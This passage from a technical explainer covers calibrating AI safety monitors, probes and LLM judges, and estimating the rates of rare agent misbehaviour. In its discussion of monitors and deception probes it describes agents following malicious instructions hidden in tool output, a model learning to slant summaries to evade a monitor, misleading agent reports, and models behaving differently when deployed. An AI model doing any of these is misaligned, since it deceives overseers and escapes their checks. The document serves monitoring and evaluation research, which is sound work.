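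Liu and colleagues found that six of the nine guards were overconfident, often with confidence above 90%. They report misses and false alarms separately only for the Llama Guard family, where misses were usually more common. On WildGuardMix, which includes ordinary and adversarial prompts, the first Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones.

Their figures also include a case of underconfidence. Llama Guard 3 missed one of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, all of which are harmful, yet its ECE was 0.076. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, here 0.01, so nearly all of this error was underconfidence. Even a guard that is well calibrated on mixed traffic will be underconfident on a benchmark with no harmless prompts. If 90% of the prompts it scores at 0.9 are harmful, removing the harmless ones raises that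 share to 100%, but the score stays at 0.9. Some of the variation in ECE between benchmarks therefore comes from their base rates.

Calibration was much worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On about 600 of these attacks, the guards' ECE ranged from 0.35 to 0.69 for the prompts and from 0.12 to 0.31 for the responses. WildGuard classified the prompts best, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but still had an ECE of 0.35. Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do.

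Calibration also depended on which model wrote the responses. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on responses from Solar. These groups contained only 69 and 45 responses, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Every guard had an ECE of zero on GPT-4's responses, which were easy to classify because they were clear refusals. A team that replaces the model under test should therefore recheck its guard's calibration, even if the guard and the rules stay the same.

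### What temperature scaling and related fixes achieved

Liu and colleagues first fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which many harmless requests sound dangerous, and then used that temperature on all the other benchmarks. For prompts, this lowered average ECE by at most 0.022. For responses, it lowered ECE by up to 0.033 for eight guards and raised it from 0.114 to 0.145 for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated.

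They then fitted temperatures for three guards on 100 labelled cases from WildGuardMix. The table gives the ECE on that benchmark's test set.

| Guard and task | Raw | Temperature from 450 XSTest labels | Temperature from 100 WildGuardMix labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 0.286 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 0.268 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.164 |
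| Llama Guard, responses | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.086 |

The 100 labels from the target population worked better in every row than the 450 from another population. The error is still large for prompts, probably because a guard that misses many harmful cases needs an upward shift in its log-odds, which temperature scaling can't provide. Platt scaling can provide that shift, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

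Two score corrections tested on six guard models need no labels. One of them, contextual calibration, runs the guard on a blank space and subtracts the resulting log-odds from the log-odds for every input. Llama Guard 3 gives the blank a 90.5% chance of being safe, so the correction multiplies the model's odds of "unsafe" by 9.5 for every input. Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, by up to 0.029.

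Whether contextual calibration helps depends on the base rate of harmful prompts. WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% chance of being safe, so contextual calibration makes it flag far more prompts. WildGuard's ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.001 on a benchmark where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on one where 31% are. On traffic where 2% of prompts are harmful, the method would probably make calibration worse.

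Batch calibration subtracts the log-odds of the guard's average probability over a batch of cases, which in effect assumes that about half of them are harmful. In the running example, the judge's average score is 0.132, so this method adds 1.88 to every log-odds. The scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.98 and 0.42, and their average rises to 0.44, although the true rate is 0.02. The best shift was −2.84, in the opposite direction.

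### Later tests of guards

Temperature scaling did much better in a test without any shift. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. The general-purpose models had ECEs between 0.13 and 0.37. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items cut the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

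Lower calibration error did not make Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, useful. It flagged 85% of the harmless content and classified only 54% of all items correctly. As with the weak judges in the last section, the fitted temperature (here 9) simply moved most probabilities close to 0.5.

Hu also found that small changes to the prompt can change a model's errors. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed a model's tendency to flag too much or too little in four of 12 tests. A calibration map fitted with one version of the prompt may therefore fail with another.

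The dedicated guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models. Their average ECE was 0.13 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

Changing how a guard is trained can also improve its calibration. LLaDA-Guard (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, *Safety Reconstructed*, 2026) estimates the probability of a text under two assumptions, that it is unsafe and that it is safe, and uses the logarithm of their ratio as its log-odds. Its average ECE on held-out benchmarks was 0.0875, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful text above safe text. The ratio gives the correct odds only when half of the cases are harmful, so at a 2% base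 rate the log-odds would still need the correction of −3.89 from an earlier section. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to treat paraphrases alike improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling did.

### Severity scores for coding agents

Some monitors rate how serious a failure is instead of giving a verdict. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared 16 language models that rated 2,904 transcripts from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). Apollo started from real coding sessions and had a language model insert failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions.

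The reference scores came from several other rounds of grading and correction by models that knew what had been inserted. Staff refined this pipeline until it matched their own view in 99 of the 100 cases they checked. The study measures "calibration" as the average gap in points between a judge's scores and the reference scores, so a judge could match every reference score even if none of its scores corresponded to a probability.

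Some judges were more severe than others. In one transcript, an agent that was asked to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline, changing data that would be hard to restore. In another, an agent saved a website token to a file after correctly noting that such tokens are public by design.

| Judge | Production pipeline | Website token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
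| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

A team that reviewed every transcript scored 7 or higher would read both transcripts with GPT-5.5 as the judge, only the first with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither with a Claude model. A threshold or calibration map chosen for one judge therefore doesn't carry over to another.

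Averaging in a second score from the same judge did little to reduce the error, because averaging reduces random variation but not bias. Suppose a judge scores one point too high on average, with a standard deviation of half a point. Its average squared error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for one call and 1 + 0.125 = 1.125 for the average of two. If the second call goes to an equally variable judge that scores one point too low on average, the biases cancel and the error is 0.125.

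Real biases cancel much less completely. The average gap was 0.90 points for GPT-5.5 alone, 0.85 after adding Opus 4.8 and 0.82 after also adding Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo Research chose these combinations on the same transcripts it tested them on, so even these small gains are probably overestimates. Mixing developers mattered because models from the same developer often made the same errors; correlations among Claude models reached 0.78. A team with a few dozen human labels could also estimate a judge's average bias and subtract it.

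Apollo Research acknowledges that the reference scores limit what the study can establish. If the reference pipeline has the same bias as a judge, that judge's error looks smaller than it is. Sonnet 5's and Opus 4.8's rankings of the transcripts correlated more strongly with each other (0.93) than any judge's ranking did with the reference (at most 0.90), which could reflect shared insight or shared mistakes. Turning severity into a probability would still require human labels and a calibration map.

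### Thresholds set on ordinary traffic

A team that only wants to limit false alarms can set a threshold without estimating probabilities. It runs the monitor on ordinary traffic, assumes that nearly all of it is harmless, and picks a score that only 5% of cases exceed. It needs no harmful examples for this. A change in the base rate doesn't affect the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that are flagged. But the threshold can fail if the harmless cases change.

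*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates how many labelled negatives are needed to support a given false-alarm limit. Suppose a team sets the threshold at the highest score among m labelled negatives. If more than 5% of all negatives score above that threshold, all m must have come from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of at most 0.95^m. This is below 5% only if m is at least 59. For a 10% false-alarm limit, the minimum is 29, and for a 1% limit it is 299. The 25 negatives in the running example are too few to support a limit below about 11%.

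A threshold set on single steps will produce far too many false alarms on whole transcripts. If each of ten steps in a harmless transcript has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Gao tested three monitors that combined a probe on a model's internal activations with features of the text, and set their thresholds on separate calibration data with 95% confidence. One monitor predicted whether a request was high-stakes, another whether a model would refuse, and the third whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output.

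| Target | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | Actual false alarms | Detected, 10% limit | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Hijacked agents | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20% |

For hijacked agents, the false-alarm rate was twice the 10% limit. The probe alone did nearly as badly, with 14 false alarms among 75 negative cases. Gao calculates that this many would occur about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. Another probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. A fourth setting had only 23 negative cases for calibration, too few for either limit, so Gao set no threshold.

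Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained probes to detect misleading reports by agents that use software tools. Their probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the positives with a threshold set to allow 2% false alarms on neutral turns, and 18.9% with one set to allow 1%.

If those rates held in the running example, the 2% threshold would find about 114 of the 200 forbidden actions and raise 196 false alarms. The 1% threshold would find 38 and raise 98, so only 28% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 37% at the 2% threshold. Actions with the highest scores would then be less likely to be forbidden than those scoring just below them, a pattern that neither isotonic regression nor an increasing Platt curve can represent. This may be chance, since the detection rates match 7 and 21 detections out of only 37 positives.

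Another common shift is from short inputs to long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A design that took a weighted average over the words raised too many false alarms, and using only the highest-scoring words worked better.

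Their combined system uses the probe's score only when it is very high or very low, and sends the remaining prompts, about 8%, to a larger language model. The system had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. This is a sensible way to use a poorly calibrated score, because the probe has to be reliable only at the two ends of its scale.

Changing the threshold can't help if a shift destroys the ranking. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean text performed far worse when the writing style changed. Training on varied styles restored average AUROC to 0.979–0.983, even on styles absent from training. Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing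 the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because the choice used the test results.

### Staged positives and disputed labels

Natural examples of misaligned behaviour are rare, so researchers often stage them. AgentDecept put nine models under pressures that could cause them to mislead users, but the judge found no deception in any Claude Opus 5 transcript on which it could reach a verdict. Zhang and colleagues had so few natural examples of concealment and evasive wording that they had a language model write more. Other researchers instruct an agent to misbehave, then delete the instruction from the transcript.

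Staged positives are often more blatant than natural ones. In the running example, 80% of real forbidden actions score 0.9. Suppose 96% of staged ones do. If a team fits its calibration map to the staged positives and then corrects for the 2% base rate, the probability at a score of 0.9 will be 0.44 instead of 0.40, which hardly matters. But the probability at a score of 0.1 will be 0.0008 instead of 0.0042. The team will then expect eight forbidden actions among the low-scoring transcripts when there are 40, and adding more staged examples won't correct this error.

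What counts as a positive can also be unclear. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some goal. They discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. It was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. The model may have planned to fool the monitor or merely picked up a habit, and the summaries could look the same either way.

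Smith and colleagues raise two more problems. Many tests place a model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, so the model may only be role-playing. A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case its false statement is a mistake rather than deception.

"Intentionally misaligned" is hard to define for the same reason. Suppose an agent deletes a log it was told to keep, and writes in its reasoning that the log would expose an earlier mistake. Most readers would call this intentional. Without that sentence, the deletion could be an accident. People who test a classifier by searching for misbehaviour it misses will tend to remove such sentences and end up with transcripts that nobody can label confidently. Labelling only whether the agent deleted the log avoids this problem, but the calibrated probability then doesn't measure intent.

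Readers disagree even when they have a written scoring guide. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), three trained annotators scored customer-service conversations. On one safety measure for retail conversations, their average scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 under one of three test conditions. For telecom conversations, human scores on two safety measures were three to six times as high as the model judges' scores. Even specialists at Apollo Research considered both 7 and 8 justifiable for the production-pipeline transcript. With a review threshold of 8, the choice between those scores would determine whether the transcript was reviewed.

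When positives are rare, even a few labelling errors can greatly inflate their observed rate. If readers wrongly mark 1% of the negatives in the running example as positive, the observed rate among low-scoring transcripts rises from 0.4% to 1.4%, while the rate among high-scoring ones barely changes. Reading every low-scoring transcript labelled positive a second time would catch most of these mistakes with little extra work.

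Finally, the system being judged may change its behaviour. Developers retrain agents, and training one against a monitor's scores could teach it to misbehave in ways that score low. Smith and colleagues also warn that a model might behave well in tests and differently once deployed. Past labels may therefore not describe future cases, which is another reason to include low-scoring transcripts when collecting fresh labels.

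## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

Safety reports often give a single rate for a behaviour, such as the share of runs in which a model cheated. The share of runs that a judge flags equals the true rate only if the judge's false alarms and misses are equal in number. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms usually far outnumber misses, so the flagged share is too high.

Suppose the judge in the running example either flags a transcript or doesn't, without giving a score. Its sensitivity, the share of positives it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of negatives it leaves unflagged, is 0.95. Among the 10,000 transcripts, it flags 180 of the 200 positives and 490 of the 9,800 negatives, or 670 in total. Using the flagged share as the estimate would therefore give a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%.

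Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the flagged share is too high whenever the true rate is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity),

and too low above it. For this judge the crossover is at one third. The flagged share also understates changes. If developers halved the true rate to 1%, it would fall only from 6.7% to 5.9%.

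### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An earlier section estimated a base rate by inverting the confusion matrix. In terms of sensitivity and specificity, that formula is

rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In this example, the formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, the correct rate. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, the formula assumes that the judge flags positives more often than negatives.

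The trouble is that somebody has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labels. Write θ for the rate, p for the flag rate among n transcripts, q₁ and q₀ for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled positives and negatives. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J².

With 25 labelled positives and 25 labelled negatives, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the middle term, which reflects error in the specificity. The standard error of the specificity is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 25) = 0.044. Multiplying this by 0.98/0.85 gives a standard error of 5 percentage points in the estimated rate, two and a half times the rate itself.

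The estimate depends on how many of the 25 negatives the judge happens to flag. It is 7.4% if the judge flags none, 3.1% if it flags one, and negative if it flags two or more, which happens 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues' software would report a negative estimate as zero, so a team could publish a rate of 0% for a behaviour that occurred 200 times.

Their 95% interval, which adds a few imaginary cases to each count to make it more reliable in small samples, at least shows how uncertain the estimate is. With one false alarm among the negatives and 23 of the 25 positives flagged, it runs from 0 to 9.4%. The upper limit depends largely on the flag rate. If a judge catches 90% of positives and flags 6.7% of transcripts, the true rate cannot be above 0.067/0.90, or 7.4%, whatever the judge's specificity.

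Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a labelling budget. For an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)].

This is about 10 for the running example, so 45 of the 50 labels should be negatives. Their procedure first labels ten of each kind to get rough error rates, so the split becomes 40 negatives and 10 positives. The standard error falls from 5 points to 4. Reducing the specificity's contribution to half a point would take about 2,500 labelled negatives.

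The method does better on common outcomes. Simulations used a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 unlabelled cases and 200 labels. Across 21 true rates between 0 and 1, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected share of flagged cases almost never contained it, except at a few rates. Lee and colleagues also estimated how often people preferred each of six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. With a tenth of the votes used as labels, the intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

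### Averaging calibrated probabilities

A second method uses the share of positives among flagged transcripts and among unflagged ones, instead of the judge's error rates. In the traffic, 180 of the 670 flagged transcripts are positive (0.27), as are 20 of the 9,330 unflagged ones (0.002). Assigning each transcript the share for its verdict and averaging over all 10,000 gives 2%, as it must by the first section's result on calibrated probabilities. The same method works for a judge with finer scores if a Platt or isotonic map converts each score to a probability.

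The shares must come from transcripts drawn at random within each verdict. A map fitted on the half-positive calibration set would give 0.95 and 0.10, averaging 15%. The odds correction for single cases would fix this, but it requires the base rate, which the team is trying to find.

### Prediction-powered inference

A third method, from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), takes the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled cases and subtracts its average error on a labelled random sample. The error on each case is the judge's verdict (1 or 0) minus the label. Suppose the judge flags 6.7% of the unlabelled transcripts, and readers label 50 random transcripts and find one forbidden action, which the judge flagged, and two false alarms. The average error is 2/50, or 4%, so the estimate is 6.7% − 4% = 2.7%. One more false alarm in the sample would lower the estimate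 to 0.7%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. Its standard error is

√( variance of (verdict − label)/m + variance of the verdict/n ),

for m labelled and n unlabelled cases. The method helps when the judge's errors vary less than the labels do. They don't here, because the judge is wrong on 5% of transcripts and only 2% are positive.

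A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

share of positives in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the traffic − flag rate in the labelled sample).

Setting λ = 0 uses hand labels alone, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a suitable λ keeps the variance no higher than with hand labels alone. In the running example, the best λ is 0.27, which would change the estimates from the two samples just described from 2.7% and 0.7% to 2.2% and 1.7%.

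In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the variance of these methods in large samples without shift. They prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. PPI++ with the best weight has a lower variance still, and for yes/no verdicts no other well-behaved estimator can have a lower one. Averaging the observed shares of positives is equally good for yes/no verdicts because it makes the same correction. With finer scores the two corrections can differ, and when they do, a flexible calibration map gives shorter intervals than a single weight.

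### When hand labels alone do better

The table applies the large-sample formulas to the running example, with 50 labels for each method.

| Method | How the team picks its 50 labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 25 positives, 25 negatives | 5.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 10 positives, 40 negatives | 4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | at random | 3.1 |
| Hand labels alone | at random | 2.0 |
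| PPI++, or averaging calibrated probabilities | at random | 1.7 |
| Averaging calibrated probabilities | 25 flagged, 25 unflagged | 1.0 |

Using the hand labels alone works better than the methods in the first three rows. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition for Rogan-Gladen to have a lower variance than hand labels alone, assuming a random labelled sample and unlimited judge verdicts. This judge meets it only if the true rate is between 7.6% and 87%. At 2%, Rogan-Gladen needs 3.4 times as many labels for the same precision. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, Rogan-Gladen has no advantage at any true rate unless both exceed 85%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues assessed this way on Chatbot Arena qualified, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

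PPI++ avoids the choice, since it falls back on the hand labels when the judge is poor. But the gain here is small, because adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts to 50 random hand labels gives an estimate only about as precise as 65 hand labels would give alone.

Chen and colleagues' test on real votes supports the same conclusion. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using two judges and 41 to 49 labelled votes per pair. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for prediction-powered inference and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. Chen and colleagues don't report intervals for hand labels alone, but the textbook formula gives a width of 0.24 to 0.26 for samples of that size. The judges apparently added almost no precision, which is unsurprising because their estimated J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

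The last row of the table does best because, as explained earlier, the verdicts decide which transcripts people read. Its standard error should be treated with caution, though. A sample of 25 unflagged transcripts will contain no positives 95% of the time, and the estimate will then be about 1.8%, from the flagged group alone. That is close to the truth, but the team can't know this from such a small sample. Finding no positives in 25 transcripts is compatible with a rate of up to 11% among the unflagged ones, which make up 93% of the traffic.

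### Which shifts each method survives

Lee and colleagues say that their Rogan-Gladen estimator stays unbiased when the calibration and test data come from different distributions, and that the alternatives don't. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed close to 50%, whereas prediction-powered inference would give 40% at a calibration rate of 25%.

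The claim is correct for label shift, which they simulated. They assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both datasets, and acknowledge in an appendix that response length, style or prompt type could break this assumption. It does not hold under covariate shift or conditional shift.

As an example of covariate shift, suppose the classifier's specificity of 0.95 is an average of 0.99 on coding transcripts and 0.91 on browsing transcripts, with equal numbers of each. The behaviour occurs in 2% of both kinds, and sensitivity is 0.90 on both. If browsing grows to 80% of the traffic, the overall specificity falls to 0.926 and the flag rate rises to 9.1%. Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates then gives an estimate of 4.8%, although the true rate is still 2%.

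As an example of conditional shift, suppose the earlier rule change about a colleague's mailbox makes another 100 transcripts positive, but the judge still applies the old rules. The judge's flag rate doesn't change, so no estimate based on old labels changes either. The table shows what each method would estimate with unlimited labels from the old population.

| Change | True rate | Rogan-Gladen | Average of calibrated probabilities | Prediction-powered inference |
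|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set half positive, traffic 2% (label shift) | 2% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 9.2% |
| Browsing grows from 50% to 80% (covariate shift) | 2% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| New rule, same judge (conditional shift) | 3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Averaging calibrated probabilities performs best in the second row partly because the method is biased towards the old base rate, which didn't change there. Old labels can still be enough under covariate shift if the team knows what changed. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's estimate and then combining them. Treating coding and browsing as separate groups gives the right answer, but splits the labels between them.

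A random sample from the target, labelled under the current rules, deals with all three rows. Prediction-powered inference is then unbiased under any shift, though it loses this guarantee without target labels. Averaging calibrated probabilities also works if the calibration map is fitted to this sample.

### Comparing two models with one set of labels

The assumption of constant error rates matters most when a team estimates a judge's error rates from one model's labelled outputs and reuses them for the next model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges read the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option.

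In biology, Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. The table shows the judge's estimates of Gemma's lead.

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
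| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from both models | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

With shared error rates, Rogan-Gladen divides the raw gap by J, about 0.38 here, so it can't correct a wrong sign. In this case it made a wrong answer much more extreme. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the lead. Fiedler also proves that PPI++ can't avoid the problem if it reuses labels from another model and has to stay unbiased, because its weight must then be 1/J, which makes it the same as Rogan-Gladen.

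Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models. In biology the check showed a clear difference. In mathematics the interval for the difference included zero, so the check did not detect a clear difference, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level.

When the behaviour is rare, it is nearly impossible to check whether the judge's specificity is similar enough across agents. If the running example's judge had a specificity of 0.94 on a new agent instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would rise from 2% to 3.2%. Reliably detecting that difference in specificity would take around 8,000 labelled negatives from each agent.

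Separate correction can make rankings less accurate. Lee and colleagues checked how often each method put their six Chatbot Arena models in exactly the right order. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, correction raised this from 0% to 37% of random splits. With GPT-4.1, whose raw verdicts already ranked the models well, correction lowered it from 86% to 46%. Correction helped GPT-4.1 only when they used 40% of the votes as labels, raising the figure from 61% to 75%.

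### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) builds a full procedure around averaging calibrated scores. A cheap judge scores every response, a more expensive source labels a small share, and isotonic regression maps the scores to those labels. The map can also account for response length, because judges often favour long answers. The procedure then adds the average difference between label and mapped score on the labelled cases. This is the prediction-powered correction again, applied to calibrated rather than raw scores.

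One test used 4,961 prompts and five systems, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the costlier source of labels. Intervals around the raw average judge scores never contained the true value. Intervals that treated the fitted calibration map as exact contained it 15 to 52% of the time, while those that refitted the map on resampled data contained it about 95% of the time. Error bars computed from thousands of judge scores can therefore be too narrow if they ignore the uncertainty from calibrating on only a few labels.

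Calibration mattered less for ranking. Raw scores ordered 91% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 94% for the recommended method. When GPT-5 labelled 5% of the responses, the total cost was about a fourteenth of the cost of having it label all of them. Because the labels came from another model, the experiment shows that a cheap model can approximate an expensive one's labels, but those labels may not agree with people's.

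The most useful part for shifting data is an audit. Before reusing the map on a new system, the team labels 50 to 200 of its responses and tests whether the average difference between label and mapped score is zero. Three of the four new systems passed. The fourth, which was instructed to be unhelpful, failed with an average difference of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend not reporting a level in such cases. In a separate test on code, GPT-4o-mini failed the audit when it judged its own outputs.

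In the running example, an audit of 50 random transcripts would show that the map whose predicted probabilities average 15% is wrong. It would usually miss a rise in the true rate from 2% to 4%, because its standard error is nearly 2 percentage points. Passing the audit is therefore only weak evidence that the estimated rate of a rare behaviour is accurate.

Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Rogan-Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers, about half of them positive. Without shift, their method was far more precise, with 95% intervals of ±1.5 points compared with ±13.6, partly because Rogan-Gladen reduces each score to a verdict. They then changed the share of positives in the calibration set to 30% and to 70%. Their method's estimates moved by 14 points in each direction, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. These results confirm Lee and colleagues' claim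 in the case of label shift.

### Reporting a judged rate

Fiedler ends with a checklist for reports, and most of it carries over to safety evaluations. A report should state:

- whether the rate is the raw flagged share or a corrected one, and by which method
- how many labels the correction used, how the team chose them, and which model's outputs they came from
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals
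- an interval for the rate, and which sources of error it covers
- for a comparison, how much J differs between the models.

When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result. For rare behaviours, the raw counts also belong in the report, because a specificity of 0.96 is much less certain if it comes from classifying 24 out of 25 negative examples correctly.

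A team with 50 random labels might write: "The judge flagged 670 of 10,000 transcripts. Readers checked 50 others, drawn at random from the same traffic, and found one forbidden action. We estimate a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 11%." This interval uses only the hand labels, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about the judge. It is very wide, but narrowing it would require more labels or an assumption that the report should state. For behaviours so rare that no practical sample would contain one, teams need other methods, such as the low-probability estimation described in *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute.
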